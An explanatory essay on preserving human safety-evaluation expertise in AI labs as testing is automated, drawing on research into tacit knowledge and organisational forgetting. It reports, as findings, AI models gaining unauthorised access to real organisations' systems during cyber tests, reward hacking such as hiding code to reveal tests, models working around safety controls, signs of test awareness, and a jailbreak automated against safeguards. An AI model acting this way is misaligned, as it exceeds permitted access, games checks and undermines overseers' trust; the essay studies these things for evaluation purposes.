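# Keeping safety and evaluation expertise in AI labs as evaluation is automated

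## What safety evaluators do, and why automation raises a question about expertise

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a lab releases a new model, some of its staff try to find out how dangerous the model is. They think of ways it could do harm, build tests, attack it, read the record of what it did, and tell the company's leaders how they interpret the results. Labs now give a growing share of this work to other AI models, which write attacks, score answers and summarise records. This saves a lot of labour, but it raises the question of what happens to the people who used to do the work by hand, and to the knowledge they never wrote down.

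### The basic terms

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Engineers at Anthropic describe an evaluation as an input to the model plus some grading logic for the output. Older tests were often a single question and answer. Current models use tools and work through long tasks, so a test can take many steps, and it produces a transcript, the full record of what the model said and did.

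Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that its main advantage over a fixed test is that a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. Anthropic has a standing group for this, and its *Frontier Red Team* page says the group stress-tests systems to learn the full extent of what they can do. Red teamers find failure modes, which are distinct ways a model, a safeguard or a test goes wrong.

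A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of OpenAI's rules in which a "High" model could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open a new route. In November 2026 OpenAI placed its model GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

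A system card is the safety report that a lab publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes sections on jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training), false statements and deception of users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. In it, Anthropic reports running most of the evaluations in-house. So the people who know how those tests were developed mostly work for the company that sells the model.

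### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and wants to know whether it could help someone with little technical training break into the control system of a town's water supply. This example uses an invented lab, evaluator and numbers to illustrate real practices.

The evaluator first has to define a specific harm, because "hacking" is too vague to test. She asks who the attacker is, which step stops them today, and how far they could already get with ordinary tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for measuring what they call harmful capability uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a user gets from the model beyond what those tools provide. A model can search the literature and draft forty attack routes in a few minutes. The evaluator picks the ones a real attacker would try, and she may notice that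 the most likely route is missing.

Next she designs the test. She will build an imitation of the plant's network, with no connection to the internet, and count a run as a success if the model opens a particular valve. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports: what a model can do at its best, how well safeguards hold, or how two models compare. Hers tests the first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that domain expertise inform both the design of tests and the interpretation of results. An example in Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* shows why. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a test of refusals, but a person in danger may need a kind answer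 and a pointer to human help. An evaluator who doesn't know this won't see that the test measures the wrong thing. Models do much of the building, though. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an open-source tool that audits a model by putting it through model-generated situations, came with 70 new scenarios. In the invented lab, a model writes most of the code for the imitation plant.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. A failure means little if the evaluator gave the model poor tools. Results depend heavily on the budget and on the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. OpenAI cites cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range.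 The evaluator therefore has to judge when to stop, and to report the score as a lower bound. Coding tools help here too. When the institute's experts found an attack that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every type of malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the attack repeatedly.

Running the test is now largely automated. The lab's computers make 200 attempts overnight. When the risk arises in conversation, a second model can play the user and respond to the first model's answers. Anthropic once used a Claude-based agent to test OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4o, in thousands of simulated interactions. Some tests still need people. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 lists human-run evaluations of biological and chemical risk separately from the automated ones.

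Scoring is easy when the valve is either open or shut, but in some runs the model gets halfway and writes out a plan for the rest, and someone must decide whether a novice could follow it. An automated judge, a model that scores another model's output in place of a person, can check all 200 runs against a written rubric. Agreement with people can be high. It reached 269 of 300 safety decisions in *DailySafe* (2026), a test built on everyday conversations. However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges less reliable on subjective criteria. In its guidance on evaluation design, Anthropic advises researchers to check such graders against labels from human experts and to inspect a sample of transcripts by hand, both of which require people who can do the scoring themselves.

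The judge marks 30 runs as successes. The evaluator opens the transcripts and finds that in 12 of them the model read the password from a configuration file that a colleague had left in the imitation network by mistake and that no real plant would have. Evaluators call it reward hacking when a model earns the score by a shortcut instead of the intended work, and it can change a headline number substantially. METR, an independent evaluator (an organisation outside the lab that tests its models), first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found reward hacking among the successes, and without those runs the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

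Transcripts can also contain information that no score was meant to capture. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts, which it did because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar break-out. Someone had to think of checking those transcripts, though models can do much of the reading. In the audit of OpenAI's models, for example, Anthropic combined Claude's summaries with its own manual review.

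That leaves 18 legitimate successes out of 200. This 9 per cent success rate may be plenty for an attacker who can easily retry, but it may mean very little if the imitation plant is easier to attack than a real one. The model might even have held back. OpenAI describes a test in which the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores could block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised it was being tested.

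Real system cards contain calls of this sort, usually known as expert judgement, which skilled people make when written rules do not settle a case. On a test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. On biology, it judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts, though "with some uncertainty". Models have also begun to comment at this stage. The same card includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment, which covers the model's unwanted behaviour.

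Last, the evaluator advises on release. Bengio and colleagues write that highly consequential release decisions rely partly on evaluations. A model can draft the evaluator's memo and check the figures, but she has to say whether the lab should release the new model, add safeguards first, or wait. She will often rely on her memory of earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, shows how much one verdict can depend on the previous one. Anthropic judged that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted as disqualifying, and it kept the same biological safeguards. Anyone making that comparison needs to know why those weaknesses were considered disqualifying.

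### How people drop out of the work

A lab may cut evaluation jobs. If an automated judge can score overnight what a team used to score in a month, a manager can reasonably conclude that a smaller team will do. Organisational researchers call such deliberate cuts downsizing.

An evaluation team can also shrink without any single decision to shrink it. As evaluators leave one by one for other labs, government or a rest, the lab may spend their salaries on computing instead of hiring replacements.

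A lab can also lose evaluation expertise without losing any staff, and an outsider who only counted staff would miss it. An evaluator who used to read transcripts now reads an automated judge's summaries, and opens a transcript only when the software flags one. Her title and salary are the same, but she gets less practice at reading transcripts each month. A colleague hired this year may never get that practice.

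### The worry, in four claims

People who worry about this tend to run several ideas together. It helps to separate them:

1. Experienced evaluators hold judgement that nobody has written down.
2. That judgement sits in people and in their working relations, so it goes when they go.
3. Automation removes either the people or the practice that keeps them skilled.
4. The tools do not replace what the lab has lost, and the lab is slow to rebuild it.

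In the water-supply example, the first claim is about why the evaluator thought to check how the model got the password. Perhaps 30 successes felt like too many, and she might not be able to say more than that. The second claim is about her and the engineer who will stop a run on her word because he has seen her be right before. A replacement with the same skill would not have his trust on the first day. The third claim is about what the lab does with its savings, and the fourth is about what happens when the next leftover file turns up and nobody senses that something is wrong.

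The worry is justified only if all four claims are true. If good manuals already record what evaluators know, a replacement needs only a few weeks of training. If automation frees experts from dull scoring and gives them more time on hard cases, it makes them better, contrary to the third claim. If the tools catch what a departed evaluator would have caught, expertise has been lost but safety has not suffered. Researchers have measured very little of this inside AI labs. Much of the evidence on what happens when experienced people leave comes from other industries, and it applies only to the extent that the work is similar.

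### The case for the machines

Human evaluators are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's make-up and instructions can significantly change what it finds, and that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results. This can be taken as evidence that evaluators' unwritten judgement matters. It is equally good evidence that a lab relying on one team doesn't know what a different team would have found. An automated judge can apply the same rubric to two hundred transcripts without fatigue. It makes mistakes, but a lab can rerun it, count its mistakes and publish the error rate, which few labs would do for a senior member of staff.

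Coverage is also a problem, because no plausible number of careful readers could review enough outputs to find rare failures reliably. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a person who read 300 random outputs would have about a 3% chance of seeing even one such case.

Automated tools also preserve the knowledge people build into them. A scenario in Petri's library still runs after its author has resigned, and outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute can use it too. Once the evaluator has found the stray configuration file, a colleague can write a check for leftover passwords that runs before every future test. On this view, knowledge was always easy to lose when only experts held it, and automation lets a lab store it more reliably.

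The most direct evidence that automated researchers can outperform experienced humans comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them propose ways to retrain a model to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. They also gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods beat the human ones. Giving the automated researchers the humans' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results, which weakens the case that experienced people have a special sense of where to look.

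However, this result is about repairing failures that already had public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose such failures partly so that an objective score, rather than a fallible person, would decide whether a fix worked. They contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let a machine's errors through. Before deception could be benchmarked, someone had to decide that it was worth measuring and what would count as an instance of it. The need for human expertise therefore depends largely on how much of an evaluator's job is running known checks, such as whether a valve is open, and how much is noticing problems nobody has written a check for, such as the leftover file.

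## Tacit judgement about how systems fail, and when it deserves trust

The first claim behind the worry about automation is that experienced evaluators have judgement that nobody has written down, such as the hunch that led the water-plant evaluator to the leftover password. Even if that is true, it may not give a lab much reason for concern, because many unwritten hunches are wrong. Justifying the concern requires both evidence that experts have such knowledge and a way to tell when to rely on it.

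### What counts as tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot say. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Most riders can't explain how they stay upright, and children don't learn to ride from a list of instructions.

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which go unspoken for different reasons. Relational knowledge is what people could describe but haven't, perhaps because they never noticed that a colleague lacked it. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as balance. Collective knowledge comes from belonging to a group and knowing what its members would find normal, rude or suspicious in a particular setting. No general rule captures these judgements.

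Most of what an evaluator knows is probably relational, meaning that it could be put into words but hasn't been. She could tell a new colleague to check for stray configuration files, for example, if the subject came up. Bodily skill hardly matters in a job done at a keyboard. Collective knowledge matters when she decides whether a model's reply is manipulative or just persuasive, because that depends on how people in a given setting would take it. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting, not that they hold anything collectively. A lab manager can leave that dispute open, since on either view a newcomer learns such things by working alongside people who know them. Relational knowledge matters more to the manager, since it may be unwritten only because nobody has spent the time.

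Some things missing from a lab's manuals are not tacit. A jailbreak recipe kept in a restricted folder is a secret that anyone with access can read. (The boundary is a little blurred, because the website Commoncog includes knowledge that people choose not to share in Collins's relational kind of tacit knowledge.) The colleague who left the password in the imitation network knew an undocumented fact that he could have passed on in one sentence. An evaluator may also be convinced that one company's models are more deceptive than another's. If events have never had a chance to prove her wrong, that is just an opinion, although it may feel to her like knowledge.

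### What nuclear weapon designers said they could not write down

The most detailed evidence on tacit judgement comes from another industry, nuclear weapons design. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed designers at the two American design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and studied how the ability to build a bomb had spread. They argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons, even though the physics is well established and the designers had programs of up to a million lines running on the fastest computers in the world.

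The designers insisted that the programs did not replace judgement. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the study, quotes one as saying that the programs explain 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50. Designers called a prediction of a bomb's yield "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent. They also relied on a feel for which parts of a program to trust, and for how age or a quirk of manufacture would affect a weapon. They used the same feel to assess minor defects. Factories could not afford to throw away or fully test every scratched component, so they sent reports to the laboratories, and Livermore's designers judged 150 to 200 of these a month for each weapon system. One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but failed. "It's too dynamic," he said. Interviewees thought that a new designer needed five years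 to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. They estimated that the country had between about fifty and seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

But these people had an interest in saying so. If a skill can't be written down, a government has to keep employing the people who have it and keep testing bombs so that they stay in practice. MacKenzie concedes that the testimony may need "a pinch of salt", because some of it was part of a campaign against a comprehensive test ban and some might be the self-justification of an elite whose occupation was under threat. Livermore had a stake in continued testing, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, though one veteran designer, Ray Kidder, publicly disagreed. Safety evaluators whose jobs an automated judge might take have a similar motive to say that their work can't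 be written down, so their managers should look for evidence beyond their word.

MacKenzie and Spinardi did look for such evidence. They reasoned that if documents were enough, a team with good documents should be able to copy a bomb quickly. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, with measurements. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. The head of the Soviet project later said that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The slow copy is only limited evidence that documents weren't enough, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was a massive task in itself, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

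Other parts of the record count against the designers' view. Most later nuclear states had little personal contact with earlier teams, yet their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie accepts this as evidence against a strong version of his thesis. He also notes that a large, simple bomb is fairly tolerant of error. Everyone he interviewed agreed that experienced judgement mattered for designs "near the cliff", where engineers had saved so much weight and material that a small change might make the weapon fail. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent is probably a model close to a capability threshold, where a small choice in how a test is set up can change the verdict.

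### How an expert recognises that something is wrong

The psychologist Gary Klein has an account of what happens when a result "feels" wrong. In the 1980s, he and two colleagues studied how fire commanders make quick decisions at burning buildings. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. They recognized a pattern they had met before, and it brought a course of action to mind. They then imagined carrying it out in the building in front of them, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they could not fix the first. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

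Tacit judgement requires a large stock of patterns. Researchers estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000, and the commanders had built up theirs over more than a decade. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The expert remembers something because of a cue in the situation, and need not be aware of the cue. On this account, the evaluator in the water-plant example may have reacted to runs that ended too soon, or to a score out of line with the previous model's, without being able to name either.

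Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers identified the cues the nurses were using by going through particular cases with them. Some of these cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training programme.

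This supports the idea that experts know more than anyone has recorded, but it weakens the idea that their knowledge will be lost when they leave, whatever a lab does. The nurses' knowledge was relational in Collins's sense. They succeeded where the weapon designer had failed with his textbook, though part of the difference may be due to the method. He tried to set out a whole craft by himself, while the nurses answered questions about one baby at a time.

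### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, came to the subject through judgements that failed. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt confident in them. He named this experience the illusion of validity. He and Klein expected to disagree when they compared their views in a 2009 paper, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right, and that how the expert learned is a better one.

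Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting tacit judgement. The environment must be regular, meaning that there are stable links between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had a real chance to learn those links, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers now broadly agree that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn to predict the collapse. A trader can learn very little about predicting share prices, because they already reflect any public information that would predict them. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose some hands but profit over time.

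Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

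A person may have learned some parts of a job under good conditions and others under bad ones. Auditors, for example, can be expert on hard data such as the money customers owe but much weaker on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. It leads to overconfidence because neither the professional nor her colleagues can easily tell where her skill ends.

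All this gives some support to automating evaluation. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgements with those of a formula. The formula did better in 63, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Much of the formula's advantage came from its consistency. In one experiment, a researcher fitted a simple statistical model to each of 29 clinicians, using patients' test scores to predict the clinician's judgements. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. So an automated judge that learned an expert's standards might apply them better than the expert does.

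Formulas, however, need a measurable criterion, a supply of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that the formula doesn't go out of date. Kahneman and Klein expect them to beat people where the cues are very weak, and also where the task is so predictable that people fail only when their attention lapses. Checking whether a valve opened in each of 200 runs is a task of the second kind. A failure that nobody has seen before has no similar cases to build a formula from, but an experienced person may still notice that it doesn't fit anything familiar.

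### Which of an evaluator's hunches pass

Spotting a broken test comes close to meeting both conditions. Test environments have recurring faults, such as leftover files and scoring scripts that accept incorrect solutions, and these faults leave traces in the transcript. When the evaluator suspects one, she can open the transcript and know within minutes whether she was right. She may do this hundreds of times over a few years. The feedback has one large gap because she checks only the results that bother her. If a broken test produces a plausible score, she passes it and doesn't learn that it was broken. A lab could close part of that gap by having someone inspect a random sample of results that nobody doubted.

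An evaluator also gets quick feedback on her sense of whether the model could do better with other tools or a larger budget, since she can try them and look at the new score. A higher score proves that the earlier one was too low, but an unchanged score may only mean that she has not thought of the right tools. Each new model also changes the environment a little. As an example of experts facing a situation outside their expertise, Kahneman and Klein describe a firefighting crew in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. An evaluator who knows last year's models well may be in that position without realising it.

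In some runs the model wrote a plan and stopped, and she has to judge whether a novice could follow it. She could find out by having some novices try the plan on a safe copy of the plant. If the lab never pays for such a trial, she can make judgements like this for years without learning how often she is wrong.

Conditions are worse when she tries to judge whether a model is hiding something. No record can show what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test. Labs also train models further after evaluators report bad behaviour, and the signs she has learned to look for may then disappear even if the tendency behind them remains. If she takes their disappearance as proof that the problem is solved, her position is something like the physician's, because her own checking has altered the evidence.

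The last step, forecasting whether a release could lead to a catastrophe, gives evaluators almost nothing to learn from. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 per release, a colleague puts it at 1 in 50, and the lab makes ten such releases without a catastrophe. The probability of that outcome is about 99 per cent under the first estimate (0.999¹⁰) and about 82 per cent under the second (0.98¹⁰). The outcome is therefore only 1.2 times as likely under the first estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 20. If the lab holds a model back, neither evaluator finds out what would have happened.

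A lab's leaders will ask an experienced evaluator how likely a catastrophe is, partly because she has been right about broken tests. That record is a good reason to let her stop a run, but it does very little to support her estimate of a catastrophe's likelihood, even though she may know more than anyone else in the room about what the model can do. This is a high-stakes case of fractionated expertise, in which someone is skilled at some tasks in their field but not others.

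### Cases in which judgement changed the result

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more reward hacking, which it calls cheating, than it had in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

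| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. One reason for this range is a shortage of long tasks. METR expanded its test suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Only five are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

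METR's staff made several judgements here, and they don't all deserve the same trust. People can learn to judge well whether a particular run cheated, because the exploit is in the record, although they get no feedback from it on the cheats they miss. How to count a cheating run is a convention, so no later event will show that 11.3 hours was right and 71 wrong. METR sensibly published all three estimates and called none of them robust. METR also had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but an argument from the trend would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend.

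METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection. A less experienced reader might have drawn the opposite conclusion, and an automated judge that counted incidents would record the drop as an improvement.

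Faulty tests can distort a score without any cheating. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of programming problems with tests that check whether a model's code works, and found faults in the tests of both. Such faults matter for safety decisions as well as league tables, because Anthropic included a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its autonomy evaluations for Claude Opus 4.5. Human experts are well suited to this kind of auditing, because a programmer who thinks a test is wrong can settle the matter by reading the problem and running the code.

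Anthropic has relied on expert opinion more directly in deciding whether a model could automate AI research. It based its decision about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had scored near the top of most of the relevant tests and they were no longer very informative. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, whose key question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five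 had never answered the question directly.

METR criticised the survey on several grounds. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 40 per cent chance and someone who saw none would have ticked the same box. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have biased people towards a low answer. Anthropic had questioned only the staff whose answers implied more risk, though METR saw summaries of those exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR's own trials with programmers had also made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their productivity.

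The survey asked staff for a forecast that, by Kahneman and Klein's standard, their experience gave them little basis to make. Staff who use a model all day learn quickly which tasks it fails at, but they get far less practice at predicting what it will do in three months with better tools. Anthropic's reasoning about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, relied more on what its staff could observe. Its main stated reason was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and that it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic added that early claims of large gains from the model had not held up, so some staff's first impressions had been wrong and further use had corrected them. In July 2026 Anthropic again judged that a new model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for its research staff.

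METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research, rather than on the survey. That record of public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR recommended that future surveys use a larger sample, more neutral wording and either a "<1% chance" option or a free choice of percentage. Percentages would also let Anthropic check three months later whose answers had been closest, which would give its staff some of the feedback that forecasters usually lack.

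## How organisations forget when people leave

If an experienced evaluator can usually tell when a test is broken, an AI lab may lose that ability when she resigns. How much it loses depends on whether her knowledge also exists elsewhere in the organisation. Researchers have tried for decades to measure how fast organisations lose what they have learned. Their estimates range from nearly everything within a year to nearly nothing, and all come from other industries, such as shipbuilding, ambulance services and fish processing.

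### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

Organisational memory is what an organisation can still use from its past. People hold some of it, and the rest is in routines, records and tools. In the water-plant example, the evaluator remembers that a leftover password once inflated a score. On her team, a second person routinely opens the transcripts before anyone reports a success rate. A memo records why she threw out 12 of the 30 successes, and a script now searches every new test network for leftover passwords.

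When she leaves, the lab immediately loses her memory of the episode, but it may keep the routine, the memo and the script for years. These can also stop being useful. Busy colleagues may drop the second reading because nobody remembers the reason for it, the memo may sit unread, and the script may miss a password in a new format.

Organisational forgetting is the unintended loss of such memory. Researchers usually use "unlearning" for discarding a routine on purpose, as a lab does when it retires a test that every new model passes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, which draws on work by Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips, points out that loss can be useful, because old knowledge can keep a company working in outdated ways. For example, a team may test better after losing a senior evaluator who insisted on a way of prompting that suited the models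 of two years ago.

### A model of forgetting

A learning curve describes how the cost of making something falls as the maker gains experience. The traditional version counts every unit the organisation has ever produced, so experience can only grow. To allow for forgetting, researchers use a different rule:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience at the end of period t, q(t) is the output of that period, and λ (lambda) is the share of the previous stock that is still useful. If λ is 1, the organisation loses no experience. A second equation links experience to performance, commonly in the form c(t) = A × K(t)^(−b), where c is the labour needed per unit, A is a constant and b measures how much experience helps. Researchers find the values of λ and b that best fit records of output and labour.

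Small differences in λ matter because the loss compounds. If a shipyard stops building (q = 0) and retains 75 per cent of its experience each month, about 3 per cent remains after a year (0.75¹²). If it retains 98 per cent each month, about 78 per cent remains.

Forgetting also limits how much experience an organisation can build up when it never stops work. If it produces a steady q a month and keeps a share λ of its experience from one month to the next, its stock of experience settles at q/(1 − λ), where new experience replaces what it loses. That is fifty months' worth of output if λ is 0.98, but only four if λ is 0.75. At 0.75, a shipyard that has been open for ten years has almost no advantage over one that opened last year.

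λ may be low because experienced people left, those who stayed are out of practice, someone lost the drawings, or the product changed so much that old experience no longer applies. If b is small, even a rapid loss of experience does little harm. The rule also treats output as experience, which is wrong once machines do the work. A lab that uses automated evaluators to run ten times as many tests has ten times the q, but its staff have not learned ten times as much.

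### Shipyards and aircraft plants

The best-known data come from Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. In an analysis published in 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that the yards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge each month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post about a book by the physicist César Hidalgo. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have between 3 and 14 per cent left after a year. Departures did not seem to cause this loss. The analysis included hiring and firing and found that neither contributed significantly to changes in productivity, as López and Suñé note in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*.

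Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship will probably slow down for a while, which looks like forgetting to a researcher who doesn't know about the switch. Thompson's estimates of the rate of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

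Later writers report Thompson's results less dramatically. Hidalgo's book gives a loss of 3 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave between 48 and 69 per cent after a year, and another study cites Thompson for a figure of about 35 per cent. He tried several forms of the learning curve, which may be why the quoted numbers differ. Any single λ is therefore an uncertain estimate, even for the industry that researchers have studied most.

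The Liberty shipbuilders' gains in output did not all come from learning. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker had risen greatly. Much of the rise coincided with more capital per worker and a fall in quality, which he measured by a ship's probability of developing dangerous fractures. An evaluation team whose managers count tests per week could likewise seem to be learning when it only has more equipment or is running worse tests.

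Researchers have also disagreed about organisational forgetting in aircraft production. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found strong support for it, and found that only part of a firm's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. At a lab that replaces its models every few months, an evaluator's knowledge of the last model may likewise lose some of its value even if she never leaves.

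*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports that Morris Kleiner and two colleagues disputed the role of forgetting. They compared the costs of building two airliners, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011, before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around a strike and then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had replaced the strikers on the production line, so some people who understood the work had kept doing it. Kleiner and his colleagues also built a model of MD-80 costs that included parts shortages, strikes and repairs to grounded aircraft. It closely matched the actual costs without including organisational forgetting. Strikers come back, though, so the strikes are weak evidence of what happens when people leave for good.

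### Studies that followed the workers

Most of this research treats an organisation as a single stock of experience, so it can't separate what leavers took with them from what the remaining staff forgot. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates the two by using Mississippi health department records of which paramedic attended each emergency. David and Brachet reconstructed each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 ambulance runs for injuries between 1991 and 2005. For the last five of those years, they measured performance by the time from the alert to arrival at the hospital.

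Ambulances are a good place to study this because dispatchers send the nearest free crew, so experienced paramedics do not systematically get the easier cases. David and Brachet also checked whether a paramedic's experience predicted how long the dispatcher took to alert the crew, which paramedics cannot influence. It did not, which makes it less likely that their main result was an accident of the data.

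They estimated that a company kept 77 per cent of the value of a current paramedic's past experience from one quarter to the next, but only 37 per cent of a former paramedic's. Over a year, those rates compound to about 35 per cent and 2 per cent. Skill decay among those who stayed reduced the value by 23 percentage points a quarter, and turnover reduced it by a further 40 points for those who left. Turnover accounted for about 62 per cent of the forgetting.

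This is the most direct evidence here that knowledge leaves with people, and it casts doubt on earlier studies that found no such effect. Those studies had data on how many people a firm hired and lost, but not on who they were. When David and Brachet added similar hiring and separation rates to their own model, the rates explained almost nothing once they controlled for differences between areas. A separation rate counts losing a beginner the same as losing a fifteen-year veteran, so the earlier researchers may have missed a real effect.

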